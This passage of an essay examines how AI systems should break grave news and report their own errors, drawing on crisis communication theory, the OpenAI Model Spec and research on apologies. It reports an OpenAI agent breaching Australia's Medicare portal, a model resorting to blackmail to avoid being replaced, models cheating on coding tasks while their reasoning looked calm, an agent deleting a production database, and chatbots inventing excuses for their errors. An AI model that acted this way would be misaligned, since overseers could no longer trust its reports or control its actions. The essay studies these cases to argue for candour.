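| Victim | Natural disaster, product tampering | Information and concern, if there is no history of similar crises | An outsider hijacks the agent |
| Accidental | Equipment failure | Explain that the harm was unintended or the organisation had little control | A storage service fails during a routine job |
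| Preventable | Human error, misconduct | Accept responsibility, apologise, compensate | The agent deletes data without checking what it is |

Coombs recommends accepting more responsibility when a company has a bad record or has had a similar crisis before. His scheme doesn't clearly classify errors made by AI agents. It puts technical failures in the accidental group and human errors in the preventable group. A company whose agent has deleted records will be tempted to call this a technical failure, even though someone chose to give the agent access to delete them. An agent's report should therefore state the action it took and leave others to classify the error.

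Coombs says the organisation must tell people how to protect themselves and help them cope with what has happened before it attends to its reputation. This part of the theory applies most easily to AI because it does not depend on who was at fault.

The rule that a response should match the type of crisis has weaker support. In an experiment, Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke (2010, *Restoring Reputations in Times of Crisis*) found that preventable crises damaged reputations most and that accepting responsibility repaired them best. But responses that matched the type of crisis did no better than those that didn't.

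The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches six principles for emergencies in its manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The first two conflict, because the earliest account of an emergency is often wrong. The CDC's solution, which resembles Regulation 20, is for officials to say what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing to find out. Promoting action also matters for AI agents, because giving people something useful to do restores some sense of control and, after a data loss, may save the data.

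Several experiments have tested whether disclosing a problem before someone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder", helps the organization responsible. *Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people rated a company as more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when another party did. Those who found it more credible also saw the crisis as less severe. *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin* (Claeys and Cauberghe, 2012) found that a company that disclosed first could give just the facts and gained nothing more by adding a response designed to repair its reputation, while a company that disclosed late needed such a response.

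These experiments used written scenarios and measured what onlookers thought of the organisation, not whether anyone harmed was better off. They also compared disclosing first only with exposure by someone else. They left out the case in which the secret never gets out, which is a real possibility for an agent whose log nobody reads. The experiments therefore give no selfish reason for honesty when discovery is unlikely, and a developer who wants candour in those cases has to require it.

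### How OpenAI writes the duty into its models

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version has a rule headed "Do not lie" that covers both false statements and omissions (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. This definition would cover the doctors in the first section who told cancer patients they had a lump.

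The rule also forbids white lies. In one example, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. A model that answers "I'm sure she'll forgive you" breaks the rule, even though the answer is meant to calm him. In the approved answer, the model expresses sympathy, says that nobody can predict her response and offers to talk through what he might do next. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should be polite but not tell white lies that could amount to flattery and work against the user's interest. A model can therefore deliver a biopsy result gently, but it can't tell a patient with incurable cancer that the disease can be cured.

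The 2025 version requires more of agents than honesty in conversation. A model that has acted against its instructions or outside its authority must stop immediately and alert a human without waiting to be asked. Under a separate rule, the model should acknowledge significant errors and unexpected side effects at once, before correcting course or asking for guidance. When there is a lot to report, it should put the key points first and offer a fuller record on request. OpenAI's reason for this last rule is that it lets users keep informed control without overwhelming them.

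Full disclosure depends partly on what a model does before anything goes wrong. The same document advises models to back up data before irreversible steps, try a dry run first, and record what they do and how to reverse it. An agent that kept no record can't give a full account later, however honest it is. In one of the document's examples of a misunderstood task, which is close to case C, a user asks a model to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files.

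OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 with one that its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and the guidance on communicating side effects has grown. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

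Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. One change bears on error reports. The principle on controlling and communicating side effects was a "root" rule, which nobody outside OpenAI could override, and is now a user-level rule, which an explicit instruction can switch off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Another rule stays at root level: models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that deletes something should therefore report the deletion as real even if it suspects it is in a simulation.

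All of this describes intended behaviour, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully match it. A later section covers whether agents report their errors in practice.

### Who can switch the honesty rule off

In the 2025 version, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, so a developer building a product on an OpenAI model could explicitly override it. OpenAI's example is Fred, a company's chatbot that runs on GPT-4. The developer doesn't want customers to know this and instructs the model to say it does not know or to deflect. When a user asks directly, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred.

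The objection is that a developer who can have a model feign ignorance about what it is could also try to have it feign ignorance about what it deleted. The user who most needs a candid report may be a customer of the firm that wrote the instruction. Regulation 20 gives a hospital no such option, because the duty is meant to be outside the control of the party with something to hide.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes truthfulness as a basis for trust that should not change with the mood of a conversation. If someone wants the model to depart from it, an explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible". OpenAI also does not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, since that would mean making moral judgments on a very broad scale. Some departures from truthfulness are harmless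 because they deceive nobody, such as when a satirist asks for invented unemployment figures.

The argument from legibility works well when the user gives the instruction. In Fred's case, the developer can see the instruction but the person who is misled cannot. OpenAI comments that the model should comply without policing the truth, but that using its output to mislead people may break the company's usage policies. That moves enforcement from the model to the company, which would first have to find out about the violation.

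The 2025 version limits the damage in some places. For ChatGPT, OpenAI committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and said that customisation should never override principles such as the honesty rule. It encouraged outside developers to follow these commitments but did not require them to. The document also forbids a model to lie to protect an instruction that it only assumes is confidential. An agent therefore can't justify its silence by guessing that the firm doesn't want to know or doesn't want its customers to know.

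I think the objection succeeds for grave news. There are many reasons to let a developer keep a supplier's name secret, but hardly any to let one hide a serious loss from the person who suffered it. A rule could forbid hiding such a loss while still allowing the supplier's name to be kept secret.

### Is waiting for an invitation a form of withholding?

The medical view and the disclosure view conflict over whether what a person is told should depend on how much they want to hear. In SPIKES, the clinician asks them and follows their answer, but Francis's definition of candour requires disclosure even if nobody has asked.

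An advocate of disclosure can further argue that someone who declines the details doesn't know what they are declining. A user who expects a cyst may decline because they assume the rest of the report is dull. If the AI opens harmless and serious reports the same way, as the previous section suggested, any refusal is even less informed.

However, UK law also recognises a right not to hear. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment, but added that a patient may decide they do not wish to know. Regulation 20 also provides for patients who decline to speak to the hospital. In both cases, the doctor or hospital must approach the patient first.

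So an invitation need not be withholding, provided the person knows there is news and can hear it by saying yes. An assistant that asks one question and then answers fully has delayed the news by a few seconds. It starts to withhold when it hides that there is more to tell, keeps asking after a clear answer, or treats silence as a refusal. It should give the advice to speak to a doctor soon whatever the person answers, as it does in case B, where the user declines the details.

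News that an agent has deleted records differs from news about someone's body in more than subject matter. Delay can increase the loss, because new data may overwrite the deleted records. The employee also can't decline to hear the news on behalf of the customers whose records are gone, because they have an interest in it too. And when the agent that caused the harm asks whether now is a good time, the question serves the agent's side as much as the employee's.

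An assistant should also disclose its own medical errors without first asking how much the user wants to know. If it realises that the dose it recommended an hour ago was too high, it should say that the dose was wrong, tell the user not to take any more, and ask whether they have already taken it.

Cases in which nothing can be saved are harder. An agent may conclude that it has erased the only photographs of a user's dead parent. Waiting a day would not make the loss any larger, so urgency is no longer a reason to tell the user at once. The agent should still tell the user promptly, because it still has a conflict of interest and a copy may exist somewhere it did not look. But it can follow the practice in medicine of giving the fact first and leaving the account of how it happened until the user wants it.

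### Three months in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age article from November 2026, reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

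A gap like this can include both the time a company takes to discover what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell those affected. The duty in Regulation 20 begins at discovery, so it would cover only the second delay. An agent that reported its own actions immediately would shorten the first, which is the reason for putting a duty on the agent as well as the company.

The effects were minor, so the wait probably did little damage. But the government could not check this for itself until September. For those three months it had no reason to examine its logs for this intrusion, close the route the agent had used or consider whether anyone needed a warning.

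The case also shows a limit of the Model Spec. Under the 2025 version, a model should alert a human but must not act on its own as a whistleblower. This is defensible, since an agent that contacts governments on its own judgement could do harm, but it means that an outsider hears about the breach only if the human who received the alert passes it on. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help researchers and regulators, but a victim needs to be told directly and sooner.

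### Case C, the message

On the disclosure view, the agent's message to the employee in case C might read:

> While cleaning up the database, I deleted your customer records, which you did not ask me to do. I need you to decide now whether to stop other systems from writing to the database, because new data may overwrite the deleted records and make them harder to recover. Stopping those systems will interrupt any work that depends on them. The newest backup I can find is three months old, and I have not tested it. It does not include anything your team has added or changed since then. I don't know whether anyone can recover those changes, though emails, invoices or payment records may contain some of them. I have stopped the cleanup and have not tried to restore anything. I have not told anyone else at the firm. I can send you a full list of the commands I ran.

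The heading matters because the employee may see only that line on a phone. "Database cleanup: update" would be true but would probably sit unread until the afternoon. The first sentence says who did what, because "Some records may have been affected" would leave the employee to work out how much was lost and why.

The agent puts the decision before the explanation because the decision is the only part of the message that gets less useful with every minute. It also gives the consequences of stopping the other systems, so that the employee can choose without writing back to ask. It states what it does not know instead of guessing. A guess that the data was gone for good could lead the firm to give up on a recovery that would have worked, and an optimistic guess could lead it to carry on as normal.

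The agent doesn't immediately restore the old backup because writing it onto the same disk could overwrite records that a specialist might have recovered. It is safer to restore the backup to a separate machine, with a person's approval first. Repairing the damage before reporting it would also delay the report, and a partial repair would make it tempting to send a milder one.

Whether the agent should pause the other systems is less clear. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model had to keep to its agreed scope even when stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's interest. Under that rule, the agent has to ask first, even though asking takes time. The firm can solve this in advance by authorising the agent to freeze a database after an accidental deletion, and by naming a second person to contact. If the employee does not reply within a few minutes, the agent should try that person, because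 one unread message does not fulfil its duty to disclose the error.

The agent then owes the firm a second report, as a hospital does under Regulation 20. In it, the agent should say what the recovery restored, correct any errors in the first message, and set out the sequence of events from the log. If the agent can't tell from the log why it chose to delete the records, it should say so and not invent a reason.

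The customers still need to be told about the loss. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental loss of personal data counts as a breach. A firm covered by the law must notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the loss is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It may supply the details in stages. If the risk to the customers is high, the firm must tell them too. The agent can point this out and help draft the notices, but the firm has to send them.

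## The view that a machine should report without displaying remorse

Regulation 20 requires a hospital that has harmed a patient to apologise. The agent's message in case C contains no apology. On the third view it needs none, and a machine that has caused harm should state what happened, its part in it and what can be done next, without expressing sorrow, guilt or self-reproach.

This view leaves room for sympathy. In case A, an assistant could write "I'm sorry your brother has died" without implying that it had done anything wrong. Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, complains that some researchers count every "sorry" as an apology, even when the speaker is only offering condolences. The dispute over remorse is about how an assistant reports its own errors.

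### Why leave remorse out

A person's remorse is evidence about them. Someone who is visibly upset at having wrecked a colleague's work will probably be more careful next time, and they lose some pride by admitting the mistake. A model can produce the same words without losing anything, whether or not it did anything wrong. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot that began with a complaint that a wrong answer from the other day had cost the user $130. The user did not say what the question had been. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood the frustration and wanted to make things right, although it had nothing to check the complaint against.

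Readers may also take a machine's expression of remorse at face value. Smith warns that victims can suffer further injury if they read more into an apology than it warrants. An employee who reads "I feel terrible and this will never happen again" may restore the agent's access that afternoon.

A machine's apology can also help people avoid blame. Smith makes this point about groups, whose apologies sometimes allow individual wrongdoers to obscure their own blame. If a product apologises, the customer may feel that somebody has taken responsibility for the loss, while the company that sold the agent and the manager who let it delete files have offered nothing. Yet they are the ones who can pay for the recovery or change the permissions.

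Magnus and colleagues give a philosophical reason for treating facts and remorse differently. Even if a chatbot has no beliefs and so cannot strictly assert anything, people can benefit from treating its output as assertions, just as a stargazer can use Orion's belt to find a patch of sky without believing in the hunter. An employee who reads that the newest backup is three months old learns something about the backup. If the employee treats "I feel awful" as a real apology, they learn nothing about the database and only add detail to a fictional picture of the agent. Apologies would indicate how serious a problem was if the system apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, but the employee could judge that more precisely from the number of lost records.

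A more drastic proposal is that chatbots should stop using "I" altogether. This would remove most misleading apologies, but it could also obscure who made an error. "I deleted your customer records" identifies the model as responsible, while a model that had to avoid the pronoun might write "the records were deleted".

### Smith's twelve features, applied to case C

Nick Smith, a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, described an ideal "categorical apology" in his 2008 book *I Was Wrong*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the strictest account of apology between people. Smith uses the categorical apology's twelve features as a benchmark, so an apology can lack some of them and still count as an apology.

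| Feature | What it would mean in case C | Can a model meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate factual record | Saying which records it deleted, and how | Yes, if it kept a log |
| Acceptance of blame | "I did this, and it was wrong" | In words; whether it can bear blame is disputed |
| Standing | The one apologising is the one responsible | Disputed |
| Each harm named | Customer records, three months of changes, staff time | Yes |
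| Principle named | Don't destroy what nobody asked you to touch | Yes |
| Principle shared | Being committed to that rule as well as stating it | Disputed |
| Victim treated as a moral equal | Inviting questions and criticism | Partly |
| Categorical regret | Wishing the deletion undone, and not defending it | It can call the act a mistake; the wish is disputed |
| Delivery to the victim | Reaching the employee, and through the firm its customers | Yes, with the firm's help |
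| Reform and redress | Helping to recover data and not doing it again | Redress partly; reform disputed |
| Sincere intention | Meaning it, and not just producing expected words | Disputed |
| Fitting emotion | Sorrow, guilt or sympathy | Disputed |

Advocates of disclosure already demand most of the features of an apology that a model can provide. Smith (2017), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts*, tells officials to distrust vague phrases such as "I used poor judgment" and to look for a clear account of events. Offenders should also name each harm, so that they don't apologise for a lesser one. An agent that deletes a firm's customer records and apologises for "any inconvenience" fails that test, even if its message is warm.

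It is harder to settle whether a machine has the standing to apologise. Smith holds that nobody can apologise on an offender's behalf, since a lawyer, for example, cannot feel a client's guilt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the condition more loosely, as causal responsibility for the offence. An agent that ran the delete command meets the looser version, and arguably has a better claim to apologise than a spokesperson who learned of the deletion afterwards. But it fails the stricter version if only something that deserves blame can accept blame.

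Magnus and colleagues think chatbots fail to apologise because they have neither beliefs nor intentions. They acknowledge that the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think language models probably have states somewhat like beliefs. But they argue that apologising takes more than asserting, because a speaker apologises from a first-person point of view. A model may have learned to write "I" from other people's sentences without having such a point of view.

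Part of their argument is out of date. They also say that chatbots cannot make plans or keep up long-term relationships, partly because many lose all context when the user closes the window. AI agents now plan and carry out long pieces of work, and some products remember earlier conversations. These abilities don't make AI systems moral agents, but the case that they aren't now depends more on the disputed claims about belief and intention.

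A promise to reform is easier to assess. Smith expects a human who apologises to spend the rest of their life resisting the temptation to reoffend. Apologising does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An agent that writes "I will never do this again" may start its next job with the same weights and no record of the promise.

Instead, the agent could offer something the firm can check. It might say that it has added a rule against deletion to its saved instructions, that the rule applies only when a session loads those instructions, and that removing its permission to delete would be safer. The developer could also retrain the model, but only the developer can promise that.

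### Is there a feeling behind the words?

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on emotion inside models. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

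The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "afraid" vector grew more active, and the "calm" vector less active, as the dose of Tylenol a user claimed to have taken rose to dangerous levels. The vectors also affect behaviour. In one set of tests, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it.

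Emotional language in a model's output may therefore reflect something inside the model. But Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply any subjective experience. They also found no evidence that persistent internal activity holds a lasting emotional state, though they say the model could keep track of one in other ways. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. When a user wrote about forgetting their mother's birthday, the "guilty" vector became active in response to the user's guilt. An active "guilty" vector during an apology therefore would not by itself show that the model felt guilty.

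*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) evaluates Anthropic's claim against how emotions work in living things, and discusses what it would take for a model's states to serve the same functions. In people, guilt often prompts repair and more careful behaviour. When a model reports its own error, a useful test would be whether any guilt-like state in the model also prompts repair and more care.

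The wording of a model's message is a poor guide to its internal states. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research, strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

Anthropic infers from this that training models to suppress emotional expression might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the models to hide them, a habit that could spread. This counts against the plain report, though Anthropic presents it as a risk and has not demonstrated it. If Anthropic is right, developers should be wary of training remorse out of their models, but an agent can still be open about its circumstances without claiming a feeling. The firm learns more from "I ran the command after four failed attempts to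 fix the login" than from "I was desperate". Developers can also monitor the vectors directly, as Anthropic proposes.

### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models not to pretend to have feelings, but still to respond naturally to pleasantries. In one example, a user says they feel a bit sad and asks how the model is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the model says it is sad too because cosmic rays have been flipping its bits. It also rejects a flat statement that the model is a program without feelings as "Not natural or empathetic". In the approved reply, the model says it is "chugging along as always" and is sorry the user feels down, and it offers to talk about it.

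The model can therefore say "sorry" about someone else's situation. In another approved reply, to a user whose father died last year, the model begins by saying how sorry it is. By the same standard, the model in case C could say "I'm sorry, I deleted your customer records" but not "I am sick with guilt".

OpenAI doesn't apply this view in every case. When a user calls the model their favourite AI, the approved answer includes "it means a lot", which is literally a claim about an inner state. The phrase is probably harmless because little depends on how a model responds to a compliment. A show of remorse is riskier because the reader may be deciding whether to trust the agent with another database.

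OpenAI also advises models to apologise only once per context, since repeated apologies waste time and users may find them condescending.

### The case for saying sorry anyway

Magnus and colleagues know of no scholar who argues that chatbots can offer authentic apologies. The better argument for machine apologies is that they help the reader even if they are inauthentic.

If a human contractor had deleted the records and sent the message in case C word for word, the employee might well find it cold, or suspect that a lawyer had edited it. Many people would react similarly to an agent, because people tend to apply social habits to computers. Chatbots also apologise constantly for trivial faults, so a report of a serious fault that lacks an apology could look like a denial of blame.

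Jeffrey Helmreich's *The Apologetic Stance* (2015) describes apologies as owed to the victim and as giving the victim a reason to resent the wrongdoer less. On this account, a victim who receives only a report is still owed an apology. A defender of the plain report can answer that the company behind the machine owes that apology. This answer works for a firm that can call an account manager, but an individual using a chatbot may never hear from the company.

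Apologies can also work when nobody means them. Smith describes a 2009 University of Nottingham study in which 45% of aggrieved customers withdrew their complaints after an electronic apology, compared with 23% of those offered cash. Critics of machine remorse could cite the same result, since the customers dropped their complaints in return for words that cost the sender almost nothing.

The content of the apology seems to matter. In an experiment on legal settlements by Jennifer Robbennolt, also described by Smith, 52% of participants were inclined to accept an offer when the other side had not apologised. That rose to 73% when the other side apologised and accepted responsibility, but fell to 35%, with another 40% unsure, when it only expressed sympathy. The participants were responding to a person, so the figures may not apply to software. If they do, people could react worse to "I'm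 sorry this happened" than to no apology.

The agent in case C could therefore add two sentences after asking the employee to decide about the other systems: "I should have checked with you before deleting anything. I'm sorry." This admits the fault and follows the ordinary convention without describing a feeling. It also leaves the first line for the news.

### What the experiments on AI apologies tested

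*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment with 162 participants. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot gave a fictional user, Alice, the wrong time for a booking, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching after she said she liked problem solving. They then chose one apology from each pair they were shown.

The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology added a cause for the error, such as a time zone the chatbot had not accounted for. The empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described how the error could affect the user. The same correction followed every apology.

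| Error | Ranked first | Statistically clear differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory | Explanatory beat empathic, and both beat rote |
| Invented citation | Explanatory | None |
| Gender bias | Empathic | Empathic beat both of the others |

In the booking case, people wanted to know the cause of the error more than they wanted sympathy, and a plain report can explain it. In the bias case, some participants thought that blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. An agent that explains its error should therefore first say plainly that the error was its own.

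Few participants seemed offended by a machine expressing emotion. Among those who rejected an empathic apology, 13.7% complained of unnecessary information, but fewer than 3% called it grovelling, and about as many objected to false emotion. Participants who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology. So, at least for small errors, people who doubt that a chatbot has a mind may still like it to sound sorry.

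The experiment has two limits that matter for grave news. The errors were minor, and the chatbot had already corrected them by the time Alice replied that all was well. Someone who has lost three months of data may react very differently. Every version also began with an apology, so the experiment could not test whether people would prefer none.

The preference for explanations is risky because a model can invent them. Magnus and colleagues describe a user asking a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model why it would not provide links to its sources. The chatbot cited copyright and the danger of seeming to endorse a site, and apologised. When the user objected, it withdrew both reasons, gave a different one and apologised again. An agent should take its explanation from the log wherever it can, even if a made-up one would be more satisfying.

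According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary of work by Kim and Song, humanlike agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves for a failure, while machinelike agents did better when they blamed something external. An agent reporting its own error still has to name the real cause, even when another explanation would be better received. If a machinelike agent blamed the network for its own mistake, any trust it regained would be undeserved.

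### Do agents that apologise behave better?

An apology would be more useful if it predicted what an agent did next. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested whether it does in *From Apology to Action* (2026), using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their standard version, each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives no penalty and the other receives 10.

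Two copies of the same model played each game. The researchers told them how the previous round had supposedly ended, and each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, both chose their next move. Across two experiments, the researchers collected 8,640 game records from four commercial models. The results below are from the first experiment, in which apologising carried no penalty.

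Claude Opus 4.8's apologies predicted cooperation. After defecting against a cooperating opponent, it cooperated next about 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time in this situation and then nearly always cooperated (96% and 99%), so there were too few cases without an apology to tell whether apologising predicted cooperation.

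Mistral Large 3 was an exception. After both sides had defected, it cooperated about 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not. It also apologised when it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. In the 30 such games where it had no information about earlier rounds, both copies of the model apologised and then defected.

The models chose whether to apologise, so these are associations, and the apology may not have influenced the next move. Choosing an option in a game is also quite unlike handling a customer database. Still, similar words came before very different behaviour in different models, which is a problem for anyone who treats an apology as a sign of reform. Ufeoshi and colleagues also asked the models to choose a reason for their decision about apologising. When a model had defected against a cooperator and chose "repair trust", both sides then cooperated in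 about 74% of games with Claude and 23% with Mistral.

### When an agent grovels

Some messages go well beyond an apology. In 2025, users posted coding sessions in which Google's Gemini repeatedly called itself a disgrace after failing at a task. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, attributed this to a looping bug that the company was working to fix.

A coding agent at PocketOS, a company that manages car rental data, gave a more coherent but equally abject confession after deleting the company's production database. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and listed its failings, according to the log quoted in Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*.

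Text like this can mislead readers into thinking that the model is suffering, and they may feel obliged to console it or go easy on it. If Kilpatrick's explanation is correct, the number of Gemini's insults was not a measure of distress. Extravagant wording is sometimes connected to what happens inside a model, though. Anthropic found that weakening the "calm" vector produced outbursts in capital letters along with more cheating. But the "desperate" vector could also increase cheating without any outburst, so neither a grovelling message nor a composed one is good evidence of the model's internal state.

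Self-abasement can also distort the account of who was at fault. The Gizmodo writer doubted that an agent that had just contributed to a major mistake could assign blame accurately, and said such a forceful confession would make them worry that they had made the mistake themselves. PocketOS's founder alleged that a cloud provider had also deleted the backups. If an agent blames itself for everything, the firm may not look into failures like that one. Smith says an offender may explain exactly which part of the blame they deserve, and by that standard a confession to everything is as inaccurate as a denial. The risk is greater because chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, so an angry employee could get a full confession to something the agent never did.

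The PocketOS confession contained useful facts. The agent had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only a test environment. It was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. But in the quoted passage the agent admits twice to guessing, acting without being asked and not reading the documentation, and never says which bookings were missing, which backup still worked or what the company should do first. PocketOS needed those details more than a repeated admission, because customers were due to pick up cars.

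## The view that a human should deliver the news

Advocates of hand-off think an AI often shouldn't be the one to deliver grave news, even if it prepares the person, discloses promptly or leaves out remorse. They think an AI that comes across a death or a terminal diagnosis should let a human break the news, or at least handle the conversation afterwards. Most of their argument would apply even to a model that wrote more kindly than the average doctor.

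### What a person can do that a message can't

Someone who sits with a bereaved person can hold their hand, say nothing for ten minutes, phone the rest of the family and drive them to the hospital. McCollom and Tsang accept video appointments and online records as part of modern cancer care, but they call the human connection that SPIKES fosters "irreplaceable". They don't test this claim, and the trials of communication training show how hard it is to measure what a good conversation does for a patient.

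A person in the room may also notice danger. Someone in shock may develop chest pain, try to drive or say that they can't see the point of going on. A relative or nurse can call an ambulance, take the car keys or stay the night. A chatbot can detect these signs only if the user types them, and the users in most danger may type nothing.

Another argument for having a human deliver the news is accountability. A doctor who gives a cancer diagnosis to the wrong patient can be identified, answers to an employer and could lose their licence, and the patient can go back and ask how it happened. If a chatbot makes the same mistake, the patient can complain to a company, but the company may not know the conversation took place. A doctor can also act on the news, for example by ordering another biopsy.

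The last argument is about respect. Telling the family is one of the final things anyone does on behalf of the person who has died, and advocates of hand-off think someone should put effort into it. A user who learns of her brother's death from a line between a delivery notice and a dentist's reminder may feel that nobody took any trouble over him, even if the line was accurate and tactful. A hospital doctor who tells a family has stopped other work to come and find them, though the doctor often never spoke to the patient.

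### The doctor on the robot's screen

The first example people cite is often a case from California, although no AI delivered the news. In March 2019 an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont. According to Inquirer Technology's *California man learns he's dying from doctor on robot video* (2019), his family already knew he was dying of the disease. His granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was alone with him in intensive care when a nurse looked in to say that a doctor would be making his rounds. A robot then rolled in with a doctor on its video screen.

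Wilharm had assumed the visit was routine. The doctor told them the results were back and there was "no lung left". Quintana was hard of hearing in his right ear, and the robot couldn't get to the other side of the bed, so Wilharm had to repeat the news to her grandfather. When she asked about hospice care at home, the doctor replied, "I don't know if he's going to get home." Quintana died two days after he arrived at the hospital.

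Quintana's daughter Catherine said that news like this "should be done by a human being and not a machine". Kaiser said it regretted falling short of expectations, but that doctors had visited earlier and he had not received the initial diagnosis by video call. Its policy was to have a nurse or doctor in the room during remote consultations. Krasniansky notes in *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* that Quintana allegedly had no such support, and that it is unclear whether he knew he might see a doctor remotely or had agreed to it.

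Because the speaker was a human doctor, the case isn't direct evidence on whether people should hear such news from an AI, but it does show that requiring a human speaker isn't enough. Nobody prepared the family for a serious conversation. The doctor couldn't walk round to Quintana's good ear, and a granddaughter ended up delivering the prognosis. A doctor at the bedside would have avoided most of this, and a nurse standing next to the robot might have too.

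The family's complaint was also narrower than the headline of CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die* suggests. Catherine Quintana wasn't against the technology, which she thought suited "more casual medical information". She also found the doctor very matter-of-fact, and he might have been the same in person. Steve Pantilat, who ran palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told reporters that he didn't know the details of the case, but he defended video meetings in general as warm and intimate. He added that not every conversation in person shows empathy.

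A good hand-off therefore needs a human who can reach the person, has time to stay and knows what they have already heard. If a chatbot transfers a newly bereaved user to a call centre, it follows the rule but fails to achieve most of its purpose.

### When the grave news is wrong

A false report of a death or disease does harm even if someone corrects it the next day, because by then the person may have woken their parents or booked a flight. *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement* describes a patient who received an abnormal Pap test, a screening test for cervical cancer, on a Friday evening and believed she had cancer until her clinician reassured her on Monday. No AI was involved. The result was real, but she misinterpreted it and had nobody to ask. An AI could have prevented her distress by explaining the result correctly, or caused the same distress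 by misreading it.

Advocates of hand-off argue that a human should check grave news before anyone hears it. They could cite the high hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports for some models. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the page for the test, gives a much lower rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

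These figures don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. Artificial Analysis defines the rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. For example, a model that answers 75 out of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives about 15 wrong answers, and answers only partly or declines to answer the other 10. A model can also get a low rate by declining often, even if it knows little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

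The rate also can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would misreport a death, because the test measures what a model can recall without a document. In cases A and B, the model has the email or biopsy report. A model that would guess at an obscure date may still copy "your brother died last night" correctly. More likely mistakes include attaching the news to the wrong relative, missing the word "no" in a pathology report, or shortening a message until its meaning changes, as happened with the phone summary that described a dead relative as critically ill.

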